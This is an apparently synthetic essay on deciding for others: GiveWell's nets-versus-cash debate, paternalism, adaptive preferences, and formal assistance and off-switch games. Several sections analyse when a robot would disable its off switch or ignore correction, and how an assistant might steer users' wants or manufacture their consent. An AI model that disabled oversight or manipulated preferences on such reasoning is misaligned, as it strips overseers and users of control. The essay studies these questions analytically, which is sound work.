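# How an agent that decides for others can learn what benefits them by asking

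## The problem of deciding for someone else

Doctors, guardians, charities and governments often make decisions for other people, intending to benefit them. They can judge for themselves what would benefit those people, or they can ask them and let the answers change the plan. Philosophers have argued for more than 150 years about when a person's own answer should settle the matter. Economists, physicians and people who build AI systems also face the more practical problem of how to get such answers and how far to trust them.

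A charity faces this problem when it chooses what to give. GiveWell is an American organisation that researches charities and recommends a few of them to donors. In 2012 it had just reviewed GiveDirectly, which sends money to poor people in Kenya to spend as they see fit, and a GiveWell staff member asked himself how he could defend his preference for buying insecticide-treated bed nets instead. His post, *Giving cash versus giving bednets* (2012), starts from the presumption that recipients are best placed to decide for themselves, then offers three reasons for overriding it. Nets protect neighbours as well as the sleeper (GiveWell's model attributed half of the benefit to coverage of the whole community), so a household that thinks only of itself will buy too few. The lives that nets save are mostly those of children under five, who have no money and no say. And local markets may not have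 stocked good nets, or people may have expected to get free ones eventually and seen no reason to pay.

GiveWell, with the donors who follow its advice, is the deciding agent here. The affected people are all those whose lives the decision changes, whether or not they asked for it, and the intended beneficiaries are the villagers the donors mean to help. GiveWell's own assessment is its view of what is good for the villagers, formed without their answers. It could instead use elicitation, meaning any procedure that draws out what people want or judge to be good. If the villagers said that nets were a mistake and GiveWell changed its plan, that would be correction. Cash is an odd case because the recipients make the decision, so the donor doesn't need to ask them anything.

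Paul Niehaus, one of GiveDirectly's founders, replied in the comments under the post. He found the point about neighbours the most convincing and had given to net charities himself because of it. He wanted to see data for the idea that parents care too little about their children. He thought the point about markets was too broad, since shops in poor areas lack many things for the good reason that poor people don't want to spend money on them. The GiveWell author told another reader that outsiders know less about local conditions and values but may reason with more detachment, and that paternalism is worthwhile only where the detachment makes up for the missing knowledge. He thought that this sometimes happens, but that on average one should assume it doesn't.

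In *Can Cash Transfers Save Lives?*, Walker, Shankar and colleagues (2025) studied one-time transfers of $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in Kenya, and found 48% fewer deaths before the age of one and 45% fewer before the age of five. Families who got the money worked about half as much around the time of a birth, and hospital deliveries rose by 45%. The effect on deaths faded quickly when the cash arrived more than three months from the birth. It was largest in households whose consumption rose little, which suggests that these families put health ahead of other gains. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that parents neglect their children's survival when they have the means to protect it. It doesn't settle the choice between nets and cash, since $1,000 would buy many nets. In 2024 GiveWell raised its estimate of GiveDirectly's cost-effectiveness three- to fourfold, but still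 rated the programmes it funds at least twice as cost-effective. It put more than two thirds of the $397 million it directed that year into malaria prevention. Any such ranking depends on how much a child's life counts against a family's income, and GiveWell has also funded a survey of aid recipients on this question.

### Paternalism

John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), held that society may compel an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant", though it is a reason to argue or plead with him. Mill argued from utility rather than natural right, and much of his case is about information. He held that even the most ordinary people know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, and care more about how things turn out. Outsiders rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and which they may misapply to the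 individual even when true.

This kind of argument depends on the facts. If outsiders turned out to guess well what people want, or if people chose badly by their own standards, Mill's conclusion would weaken in those cases. *Paternalism* (Arneson, 1998) describes another objection, that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whatever its consequences. Someone who holds that view can object to overriding a competent adult even if the evidence shows that outsiders guess well.

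Mill also made exceptions for children and, notoriously, for what he called "backward states of society", where he thought despotism was legitimate as long as it aimed at improvement and achieved it. The trouble with the second exception is that the ruler decides who falls under it, and people judged not yet fit to be consulted get no chance to correct that judgement.

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin gives a more exact definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. Someone acts paternalistically towards another person by doing (or omitting) something when

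1. the act interferes with that person's liberty or autonomy,
2. the person has not consented to it, and
3. the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

By this definition, a gift of bed nets is probably not paternalism. The villagers had no claim on the donors' money, and Dworkin sees no clear interference in a similar case, in which a father who distrusts one child with money leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The benefit to neighbours is also not a paternalistic reason, because it concerns other people. The GiveWell author had a wider sense of the word in mind. He was troubled by spending money to help people in ways they would not have spent it themselves. In this sense, paternalism means overriding *or bypassing* a person's choice for that person's own good. This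 fits charities and computer programs better, since they rarely coerce anybody but routinely bypass people's choices.

Paternalism can be soft or hard, and the usual illustration comes from the last chapter of *On Liberty*. A man is about to cross a bridge that is certainly unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill lets a bystander seize him, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, Mill would have the bystander warn him and then let him go, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Soft paternalism roughly matches Mill's position. It allows interference when a person is misinformed or unable to choose, or in order to find out whether he is. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop a competent man who knows the bridge's condition. The soft paternalist's act is close to elicitation, since he stops the man for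 long enough to learn what he knows.

It also matters what the person is supposed to be wrong about. Dworkin's weak paternalist interferes only with means, for example by making people wear seat belts if they care more about safety than convenience. His strong paternalist also interferes with ends, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he prefers the wind in his hair. Ben-Moshe's *Internal and External Paternalism* similarly distinguishes people who are mistaken by a standard internal to their own outlook from those who are mistaken only by someone else's. A person can say whether a plan defeats her own aims, but no answer of hers could refute the claim that her aims are wrong, so she can't correct a decider who makes that claim. Even mild interventions depend on what the decider knows about a person's aims. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler's "nudges", such as enrolling employees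 in a pension scheme unless they opt out, remove no options, but their defenders promise to steer people only towards ends they already hold, so the nudger has to know what those ends are.

### Two standards for a proxy

A patient who is unconscious or too confused to follow the options cannot answer, so somebody else, often a relative, answers as a proxy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes two standards that lawyers have developed for proxies. Under *substituted judgement*, the proxy tries to choose what the patient would have chosen in these circumstances if able to. Under *best interests*, the proxy chooses what would be good for the patient, which courts have traditionally read generically as what a reasonable person would want, with emphasis on comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of capacities. On the orthodox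 view, the proxy should first follow any instructions the patient left in advance, then use substituted judgement, and use best interests only when nobody knows enough about the patient's wishes or when the patient was never competent.

The standards can lead to different decisions in cases of dementia. A woman who prizes her intellect writes that she does not want her life prolonged if she develops Alzheimer's disease. Once she has the disease, she no longer cares about her intellect, but she likes gardening, music and the people around her. If she then catches pneumonia, a proxy who follows substituted judgement would withhold antibiotics, while a proxy who acts in her current interests would give them.

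The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (not the Dworkin whose definition appears above) sided with her earlier self, arguing that she has lost the capacity to act from her own convictions. Agnieszka Jaworska replied that a patient may keep genuine values, such as attachment to her family, after she has lost the ability to act on them, and that the proxy's job is then to carry them out. The case is awkward because somebody could still ask this patient, in a limited way, and she would probably show that she wants to go on living, so the dispute is over whether her answer counts.

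A proxy who decides by the patient's best interests still has to know the patient. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) point out that in many cases no treatment is medically superior, and the choice depends on how the patient would weigh, say, a longer life against a better one. Evidence suggests that human proxies often guess this wrong. Nobody can fully check the guess afterwards, because the patient may die or may recover with different views.

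### What people say, what they choose and how they fare

A person's stated preference is what she says she would choose, and her revealed preference is what her actual choices suggest she wants. Both are evidence about what makes her life go well, but neither is the same as her life going well. The woman's instructions about dementia were a stated preference, and she gave them about a condition she had never been in. Mill trusted choices, writing that a man's "voluntary choice is evidence that what he so chooses is desirable" to him, or at least endurable. This makes some sense, because people usually have to give something up when they choose, but not when they answer a question.

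Choices can also mislead. In *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?*, Cohen and Dupas (2010) randomised the price at which prenatal clinics in Kenya sold bed nets to pregnant women. Uptake fell by sixty percentage points when the price rose from zero to $0.60. If those choices revealed the women's preferences, more than half of them valued a net at less than $0.60, and a donor who deferred to their choices would stop buying nets. But women who got a net free were no less likely to use it than women who had paid. Women who paid more were no sicker, as measured by anaemia, than the average client, so charging more did not direct nets to the women who needed them most. Two people told GiveWell that the mothers probably expected free nets later. If so, the refusals reflected that expectation, though a shortage of cash would have produced the same data. Inferring what someone wants from what they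 choose therefore requires assumptions about what they believe and can afford.

How well a life goes is harder to measure, because people disagree about what a good life consists of. An outsider can measure it if it consists of health, income and years lived. But if it includes running one's own affairs, overriding a person takes away part of the good that the override was supposed to deliver. Some utilitarians identify well-being with the satisfaction of preferences, which by definition removes most of the difference between what people want and what is good for them. The standard objection is that people who have learned to want very little can get what they want and still be badly off.

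### Adaptive preferences

An adaptive preference is a want that has shrunk to fit bad circumstances. Khader, in *Adaptive preferences*, applies the term to people who perpetuate their own oppression and deprivation, or content themselves with it. A woman who has never known a girl to finish school might sincerely say that she does not want schooling for her daughters. A charity that acts on her answer helps to keep things as they are. This is the main argument for sometimes overriding people's answers. The problem is deeper than a lack of information, because learning new facts may not change what they want.

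In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. Her list of central human capabilities (the things a person should be able to do and be) includes items that many women have not wanted for themselves. She answers the charge of paternalism by arguing that policy should aim at the capability and leave its use to the person. For example, a government makes sure that a woman can go to school or take a job, and she decides whether to. This answers much of the objection, but not all of it, because someone still has to decide what goes on the list, and Nussbaum concedes that her idea of choice is a normative one that does not reflect how many people actually reason.

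Khader replies that outsiders misuse the argument. She accepts that adaptive preferences exist but objects to defining them as failures of autonomy, because a development worker who believes that poor women are not really choosing for themselves will discount whatever they say. *Adaptive preferences and women's empowerment*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, found this critique misguided and too sensitive to cultural criticism that is painful but reasonable. The review has a point, since a theory that could never call a want the product of oppression would be of little use to the oppressed. Even so, the practical risk Khader describes seems real, because an outsider usually sees only the choice and has to guess at the want behind it.

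*Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* gives an example of how an outsider's guess can go wrong. A mother who cannot feed her daughter marries a financially stable man so that the child will survive. An outsider may think she has accepted dependence, when she has taken the best of her few options. Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, makes a similar point against the whole argument, which she thinks rests on a questionable idea of what a preference is. Outsiders' ideas of what is good also have their own histories. Khader (2018), in *Some Thoughts About Women's Empowerment*, lists gifts for poor women that advertisements have urged Western donors to buy (a goat, a chicken, jute for making baskets, at one time a cell phone) and asks why so many people find it obvious that earning an independent income simply is empowerment.

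A decider could sort out much of this by asking more. It could ask the mother what she would do if she had her own income, or widen her options and then see what she picks. A woman whose wants have adapted deeply may give the same answer as before, so the test is not conclusive. But a decider who has never asked the question has little basis for calling her preference adaptive.

### Ways of asking

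There are many ways to gather people's judgements. Interviews let people raise matters the interviewer had not considered, while surveys put the same questions to many people. A vote aggregates many judgements into one decision. An AI system can ask its user a clarifying question before it acts, to fill in what the request left out. Ratings collect people's verdicts after the action. A proxy, who may be a person or a program, answers when the affected person cannot or has not been asked.

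AI systems face this problem because they now act for people as well as answer them. A program that books a trip must decide whatever the request left open, either by using its own judgement or by asking the user. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) write in *Positive Alignment* that more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, so a system can repeat one wrong assumption about what is good for users on a scale that no doctor or charity could match. They want AI systems that actively support human flourishing, but they admit that such systems could become paternalistic if they carry hidden value judgements and push users towards them. Their remedy is "consented guidance", in which users authorise the goals that a system helps them towards, and this works only if the system can find out what those goals are. Earp and colleagues propose a language model trained on a patient's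 own data to predict which treatment the patient would have chosen. This case is harder because the patient, unlike the traveller, can no longer tell the system that it is wrong.

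## Formal models of an agent that asks before it acts

A question is worth asking when the answer might change the decision and the expected improvement is greater than what is lost by asking. The simplest formal model has one person and one action, which the agent can take or not take. Doing nothing is worth 0 to the person, and acting is worth U, which may be positive or negative. The agent does not know U, but it assigns a probability to each value U might take.

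Without asking, the agent can only go by the expected value E[U], the average of the possible values weighted by their probabilities. It acts if E[U] is above 0 and otherwise does nothing, so it expects max(E[U], 0). If it first asks a person who knows U and answers correctly, it acts only when U is positive, and it expects E[max(U, 0)]. With c for the cost of the question (mostly the person's time and patience),

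value of asking = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0) − c

Suppose a program that books trips finds a cheap flight with a long overnight stopover. It assigns a probability of 0.6 that the traveller would be glad of the saving (U = +10) and 0.4 that the stopover would ruin her trip (U = −12). Booking without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. If the program asks and she answers correctly, it books only in the good case, for an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6.0. The gain of 4.8 comes entirely from the bookings she would stop (0.4 × 12), and asking is worthwhile if the burden of the question is smaller than this gain. If the program were 95% sure that she would be glad, asking would gain only 0.6 before subtracting that burden, and the program might reasonably book without asking.

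People also answer wrongly. Suppose the traveller gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever answer is right. The expected value of following her answer is then 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 12 = 6 − 10.8e. This is more than the 1.2 expected from booking without asking as long as e is below 4.8/10.8, or about 0.44. The limit is lower if asking itself reduces the value. At e = 0.5, her answers are no better than coin tosses, and following them is worth 0.6, half as much as booking without asking.

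An agent that treats the answer as advice can ignore it when e is too high, so free advice never lowers the benefit the agent expects. A veto can lower it, because the agent has to obey even an unreliable answer. The limit on e is a numerical version of the GiveWell author's rule for when paternalism is worthwhile. But the agent estimates both e and the probabilities for U, so if it overrates its own judgement or underrates the other person's, it will calculate that it needn't ask. The formula also counts only outcomes, so it leaves out any right to autonomy.

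### Assistance games

The formula covers one question about one action. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a longer collaboration, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. The model grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches what someone does and infers the reward function (a score for each outcome) that the person seems to be maximising. The paper describes two problems with that method. A robot that watched someone fetch coffee and adopted the same goal would try to get coffee for itself. Also, a person who makes coffee efficiently, as if nobody were watching, is a poor teacher, because she never shows the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

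An assistance game has two players, a person and a robot (which can be any machine or program). It consists of

- a set of states of the world, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a parameter θ that stands for what the person wants, which she knows and the robot does not;
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know;
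- a reward that depends on the state, both actions and θ, and that both players receive in full;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which can make later rewards count for less.

At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The value of θ never changes. Since the two share one reward, their goals can't conflict, and the robot's only disadvantage is that it doesn't know θ. The person therefore gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although neither is written into the rules of the game. A clarifying question is one more action the robot can take.

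Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the incentive to teach with an office that needs paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ. She acts first and can make two items. The robot watches and then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ = 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considered only the value of her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer that she wants staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot responds by making 50 of each, worth 50. In the game's optimal solution, she makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. A robot that assumed she was considering only her own two items would almost always be wrong when it inferred from this choice that she was exactly indifferent.

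In a simulation, a robot learned from demonstrations on a grid, with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences. The robot did better when the demonstrator chose a route that showed where all the good squares were than when the demonstrator went straight to the best one. The demonstrator was also a program, so the experiment confirms the mathematics but provides little evidence about how real users teach.

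Assistance games are hard to solve because each player's best action depends on how the other will interpret it. The original paper proved that the robot needs only the current state and its current probabilities for θ, not the full history, but the calculation is still very large. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that reduces the calculation by an exponential factor and doesn't require the person to be rational. In the larger games this method could solve, the person still acted in ways that taught the robot, and the robot earned more reward for her by interpreting her actions as teaching.

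### The off-switch game

A robot that works for someone could still do harm if she could not stop it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when such a robot would not disable its own off switch. In their one-round game, the robot is considering an action, and only the person knows U, the action's value to her. The robot can bypass her and act at once, for instance by disabling the switch. It can also announce the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off, or it can switch itself off, which is worth 0. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats this as a game of incomplete information, in which nature draws U at random and the robot knows only the probability distribution.

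Suppose that the person is rational in the narrow sense that she blocks the action exactly when U is negative. Waiting is then worth E[max(U, 0)], and the robot's incentive to wait is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

which is the value of asking when the question is free and the answer is perfect. Δ also equals the smaller of two amounts: what the robot expects to gain from actions she would allow, and what it expects to lose on actions she would block. In the booking example these are 6.0 and 4.8, so Δ is 4.8. If the robot gives some probability to a positive U and some to a negative U, both amounts are above 0 and waiting is strictly better than the alternatives. It stays better even if the robot is very confident that the action is good.

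A robot that is certain of U no longer has this reason to wait. If it is sure that U = 10, it can learn nothing from the person's decision, and the best she can do is let it carry on. If there is a 5% chance that she presses the switch by mistake, waiting lowers the expected utility by 0.5, so the robot does better to disable the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, waiting is optimal for a robot that is certain of U only if the person never errs.

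The person's decision also has to depend on U. The robot has no reason to let lightning trigger its off switch, because a lightning strike is no evidence about whether the action is good. A person's decision can be poor evidence too. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not give him an off switch, since the car knows fairly well what it ought to do and he doesn't.

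Most people fall between the toddler and the perfectly rational person. To cover them, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the robot's probabilities for U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Let π(U) be the probability that the person lets the action go ahead, π′ its slope, and C the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Then

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

The slope measures how much more likely she is to allow an action as it gets better for her, so the first part is large when the robot is unsure and she is discerning. The second part is how much would be lost if her interventions came at random. The robot should wait when the first part is larger. The paper's main example assumes that the person errs mostly when little is at stake, which is a more favorable assumption about her than the constant error rate e in the booking example.

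A robot that is too uncertain can't pick a sensible action to propose. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. Their result also depends on the switch being the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn about U elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

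Every answer reduces the robot's uncertainty, so a robot that keeps learning has less and less reason to wait. This does no harm if its probabilities are accurate, because the robot will then usually be right about what the person wants.

### When the agent has the wrong model of the person

Inaccurate probabilities can make an agent ignore correction. Suppose the booking program considers only prices and journey times, but the traveller is afraid of flying at night. She refuses one cheap flight after another, and the program can only interpret her refusals as mistakes. Milli and colleagues (2017) analysed this kind of error in *Should Robots be Obedient?* and found that a robot whose model leaves out something the person cares about obeys less than it should, while one whose model includes irrelevant factors obeys more.

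They recommend erring on the side of a richer model, because a robot whose model included irrelevant features still did better for the person than one that obeyed every order. They also give the robot a way to detect that its model is missing something. If the robot estimates θ by choosing the value that best explains the orders so far, it should nearly always obey the first order. An inclination to disobey that order is therefore evidence that the model is faulty, and the robot can fall back on obedience. They conclude that in the long run robots should decide intelligently when to obey, since a robot with a perfect model can always do better than a blindly obedient one.

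Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, is less willing to rely on the model, and constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. This can easily happen in the booking example. If the program assigns zero probability to the stopover ruining the trip, no number of refusals will raise that probability, because under the rules of probability new evidence can't change a zero.

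A small positive probability only partly solves the problem. Suppose the program assigns a 99% chance to the traveller being glad of the flight and a one in ten chance to her answering wrongly. After one refusal, it still puts the chance of a ruined trip at only about 8%, and the case for booking remains strong. After two refusals, it still very slightly favours booking, and only a third refusal stops it. This calculation treats the refusals as independent evidence, which gives the later ones too much weight when the same person is repeating herself.

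Carey would prefer systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified part of the program works as intended, though he admits that simple ways of doing this run into difficulties. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) places the two papers on opposite sides of a debate about systems that learn their reward from people, in which Milli and colleagues see as a feature what Carey sees as a bug. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) draws on Carey's result to warn that uncertainty does not secure shutdown unless the designer specifies that uncertainty properly. Carey seems right about off switches, which exist for cases where the rest of the program has gone wrong. Milli and colleagues have the stronger case for everyday requests, where blind obedience would ignore whatever the program has learned about the person.

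### When behaviour does not reveal what people want

A man buys a pastry every morning. He may like pastries and be good at getting what he likes, or he may want to lose weight and be bad at resisting. In principle, he could detest pastries and always choose what he wants least. Each explanation combines a want with a way of turning wants into actions, and all three predict that he buys the pastry.

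Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) generalised the problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Someone who always picks the option with the highest score under a reward function R behaves exactly like someone who always picks the option with the lowest score under −R, so more observations can't separate the two. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't help either, because "does the worst by −R" is about as simple as "does the best by R". Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) restate the result in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*: preferring simple models cannot separate the plausible accounts of human decisions from important rivals that fit the data equally well, including one in which people work against their own preferences.

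This undermines the value of asking as well, since an answer is also behaviour. The formula depends on the error rate e, which the agent cannot learn from any record of a person's answers. An agent that assumed e = 0.9 would book the flights that the traveller refused and turn down those that she accepted. It would expect 4.92 from doing so, the same as an agent that assumed e = 0.1 and followed her answers. If she protested, it could also interpret the protest as approval.

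The usual solution is to assume something about how people make mistakes. Many AI researchers assume that people choose better options more often, with random mistakes. Tan and colleagues object that people's mistakes are systematic. For example, the wording of a choice can change the decision, and people misjudge small probabilities. They also warn that a list of known biases may leave out an important one. They propose assuming instead that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. An agent could then learn what someone wants even from a plan that failed, and it would give more weight to decisions the person had thought about for longer.

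This assumption doesn't come from the data either, and Tan and colleagues claim only that it may avoid the problem. Still, people rely on something like it whenever they understand one another, and hardly anyone seriously thinks a friend wants the opposite of everything she asks for. In practice, the danger is in milder cases, such as the Kenyan women's refusals to buy bed nets, where several reasonable explanations fit the same choice but justify different decisions.

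### When the agent can change what people want

In the 2016 assistance game, the robot cannot alter θ, but real assistants can change what people want, and this affects what it means to serve them well. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) addresses this problem.

Suppose the traveller wants to visit a remote valley. The trip would be worth 10 to her, but the program manages to arrange such trips only half the time, so trying has an expected value of 5. The program could instead persuade her to take a package tour, which it can always book. She values the tour at 2 now but would value it at 10 once persuaded. The program should therefore persuade her if it goes by what she will want afterwards (10 against 5), but not if it goes by what she wants now (2 against 5).

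Asking her later doesn't protect her, because by then she will sincerely say that she is delighted with the tour. But the program can't simply stick to her original wants, because it would then resist every real change of mind. The dispute about the woman with dementia had the same form, except that the people deciding for her had played no part in changing her wants.

Tan and colleagues describe how an ordinary design could create this incentive. If an assistant's total reward is the sum of what it earns for satisfying each request, it does better when its user makes easy requests, so it has a reason to steer her towards them. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) imagines a subtler version, in which an assistant builds rapport with its users until they approve actions they would never otherwise have approved. The assistant obtains their consent each time, but its own conduct has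 produced that consent.

Tan and colleagues suggest limiting what the assistant compares. It would rank outcomes within a given sequence of requests but have no preference between one sequence and another. It would work hard on the trip the traveller asked for, with no dependable reason to make her ask for a different one. This approach is attractive because it deals with the incentive without having to decide which of her wants are the true ones. They concede that nobody yet knows how to build such preferences into a system at scale. The remedy also doesn't cover unintended influence, as when a traveller comes to like whatever the assistant happens to show her.

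### When there is no single utility function to learn

The models discussed so far assume that the person has a utility function, which gives every outcome a numerical value, and that the agent's task is to learn it. Tan and colleagues argue that people's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at serious risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to say which is better. She need not think them equally good either, because if she did, a small pay rise in one country would decide her choice, and it might not. Tan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences.

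If she has no value of U for the move, max(U, 0) has no definite value either, and a question about U has no correct answer, though she may still give one. Tan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from their reasons and values. They sketch a process in which a person evaluates the options by several standards, weighs the standards against each other as far as she can, and then decides. On this account, a question can help create the preference it was meant to uncover, and a differently worded question might have created a different preference.

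Spizzirri goes further, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin was right, the true utility function that the robot in an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. The robot can be unsure which utility function the person has, but the game cannot represent the possibility that she has none. Spizzirri also argues that facts about what people choose cannot establish what they ought to value. The record of a choice looks the same whether the choice reflected a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding.

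One reply is to let the agent keep several scores for each option, or a range, instead of a single number. If the move abroad scores anywhere from −3 to +8, the agent knows that its information does not settle the matter. Spizzirri answers that the agent must still take one action, so it has to weigh the values after all, choose arbitrarily or refer the decision to a human. He thinks that referring every decision to a human would be impractical at scale.

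With a single affected person, this last option looks better than he allows. The agent would need to consult her only when her values conflict, and c already represents the burden of the question. The off-switch argument also requires only that she know whether this action would be better for her than no action. People can often tell that without having a complete utility function that ranks every pair of possible lives. In the hardest cases, such as emigration, she may not know even that. Asking then leaves the decision to her, but the agent doesn't learn what would benefit her.

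Tan and colleagues would keep utility functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where they think a single score can work because people are willing to trade one thing against another. An assistant that helps someone with many parts of her life over a long period should, in their view, aim at the ideal of a good assistant instead of at her preferences. This accounts for cases in which her wants conflict or change. But somebody has to decide what a good assistant does, and settling who decides is much like settling who draws up Nussbaum's list of capabilities.

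Spizzirri's alternative is a system whose values keep developing through its dealings with people, though he leaves open whether anyone can build one. He accepts that assistance games handle uncertainty better than rival methods, and he does not claim to have proved that every method with a fixed target must fail. His argument is stronger against a system that stops listening once it has learned a utility function than against one that keeps asking. He would reply that even a system that keeps asking forces every answer into the same form.

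### Two results from 2026

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an assistant and a person with definite wants can learn to work together in a reasonable time. They play a game of many rounds. In each round, the person sees what she wants this time and takes an action. The assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1. They start without a shared language, so her actions have to signal what she wants as well as earn reward.

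The paper measures success by regret, which is how much less the person and the assistant earned than they could have with hindsight (Ask2Decide, a later test of AI agents, also has a regret measure). The benchmark is the best fixed pair of rules, one that maps her wants to her actions and one that maps her actions to the assistant's responses. The number of possible pairs grows exponentially, so nobody can check them all in a large game. The paper's algorithms guarantee about 63% of the benchmark's earnings, minus an amount that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in general, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

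This result comes from treating the assistant's rule as a menu. Each item pairs an action the person can take with the assistant's response to it, and in each round she picks the item that suits what she wants. A new item adds less to a long menu than to a short one, and there are efficient methods for problems with such diminishing returns. The total shortfall after T rounds grows roughly as T to the power 3/4. If she and the assistant agree beforehand on a code she can use to announce a change of rule, it grows roughly as the square root of T. Ignoring factors that depend on the number of possible actions, the shortfall after 10,000 rounds would average about 0.1 per round without the code and 0.01 with it.

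The guarantee depends on demanding assumptions. The person, like the assistant, has to follow an algorithm, which requires her to recalculate the best joint plan from everything she has wanted so far. The assistant has to see the true reward after every round, which is far more than most users reveal. The person's wants may differ from one round to the next, but the whole sequence has to be settled before the game begins, so the assistant cannot influence it. The paper also proves fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when later wants depend on earlier rounds.

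Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show that in some games one action by the person is enough to reveal her goal. In their example, a person and a robot are building one of two shapes from four blocks, two of which are already stacked. Shape A needs both remaining blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the last.

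A robot can fail to build what the person wants if it assumes that she places her block without considering what it will infer. Someone who wants A must place her block at the side, while someone who wants B is equally likely to place it at the side or on top. If b is the robot's initial probability that she wants A, seeing a block at the side raises it to 2b/(1 + b). With b = 0.25, this is only 0.4, so the robot still favors B and puts the last block on top, which makes B. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot puts its block at the side, which also makes B. Whenever b is below one third, a person who wants A cannot get it with either move.

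The robot that Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose assumes that the person chooses where to put her block knowing that it will infer her goal from her choice. If she wanted B, she would put the block on top, because that leaves no doubt. The robot therefore concludes that a block at the side means A, and it completes A whatever it believed at the start. They prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result in every game where each goal has its own signal and giving that signal has no downside for the person. The robot can also do this reasoning quickly, because the computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals and to the number of actions open to each player.

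The proof assumes that the person is perfectly rational and reasons about the robot in the expected way. Suppose b = 0.25 is accurate, so a quarter of people want A. If people reason as the proof assumes, the new robot always builds the right shape. But if they place their blocks without considering how the robot will interpret them, those who want B will put theirs at the side half the time and get A, and the robot will be right in only 62.5% of cases. The simpler robot, which always builds B, would be right in 75%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot at least leaves people able to get what they want, which the simpler one does not. This helps someone who knows how the robot will interpret her placement, but a robot that asked which shape she wanted would also serve her well.

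## How well people and models guess what others want

An agent that doesn't ask has to guess. The value of asking depends on how accurate its guesses are, but the agent decides whether to ask based on its confidence in them. In the booking example, a program that is 95% sure the traveller will be glad of the cheap flight calculates that a reliable answer would gain only 0.6. If such travellers are glad only 68% of the time, the answer would gain 3.84 (0.32 × 12), more than six times as much. Psychologists and medical researchers have studied both accuracy and confidence, usually by having one person predict another's answers and comparing the predictions with the real answers.

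### Imagining another person's view

People often try to understand somebody else by imagining being in that person's place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, ran 25 experiments to test whether this makes people more accurate. They also described some of the tests to 336 people online, and 68% expected participants who imagined the other person's view to do better than those who were not told to.

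In the first 15 experiments, participants judged strangers. They named the emotion in a picture of a face, a pair of eyes or a posture, or watched short videos and judged whether a smile was genuine or a speaker was lying. Participants told to put themselves in the other person's shoes took longer and found the tasks harder. They scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on average, but the effect varied between experiments. On a test with 20 smiles, the instruction lowered the average score from 13.7 to 12.2 in one experiment and raised it from 12.4 to 14.1 in another. On the lie test, both groups got just under 5 of 10 right, about chance level, but believed they had got more than 6 right.

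Imagining being someone else did make people less self-centred. In one puzzle, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside, and her sister moves it to a red one. Participants who imagined being Vicki were less inclined to expect her to look in the red container first. Imagination can correct this kind of mistake because the story contains all the necessary information, but a husband can't find out whether his wife would rather go bowling just by imagining being her.

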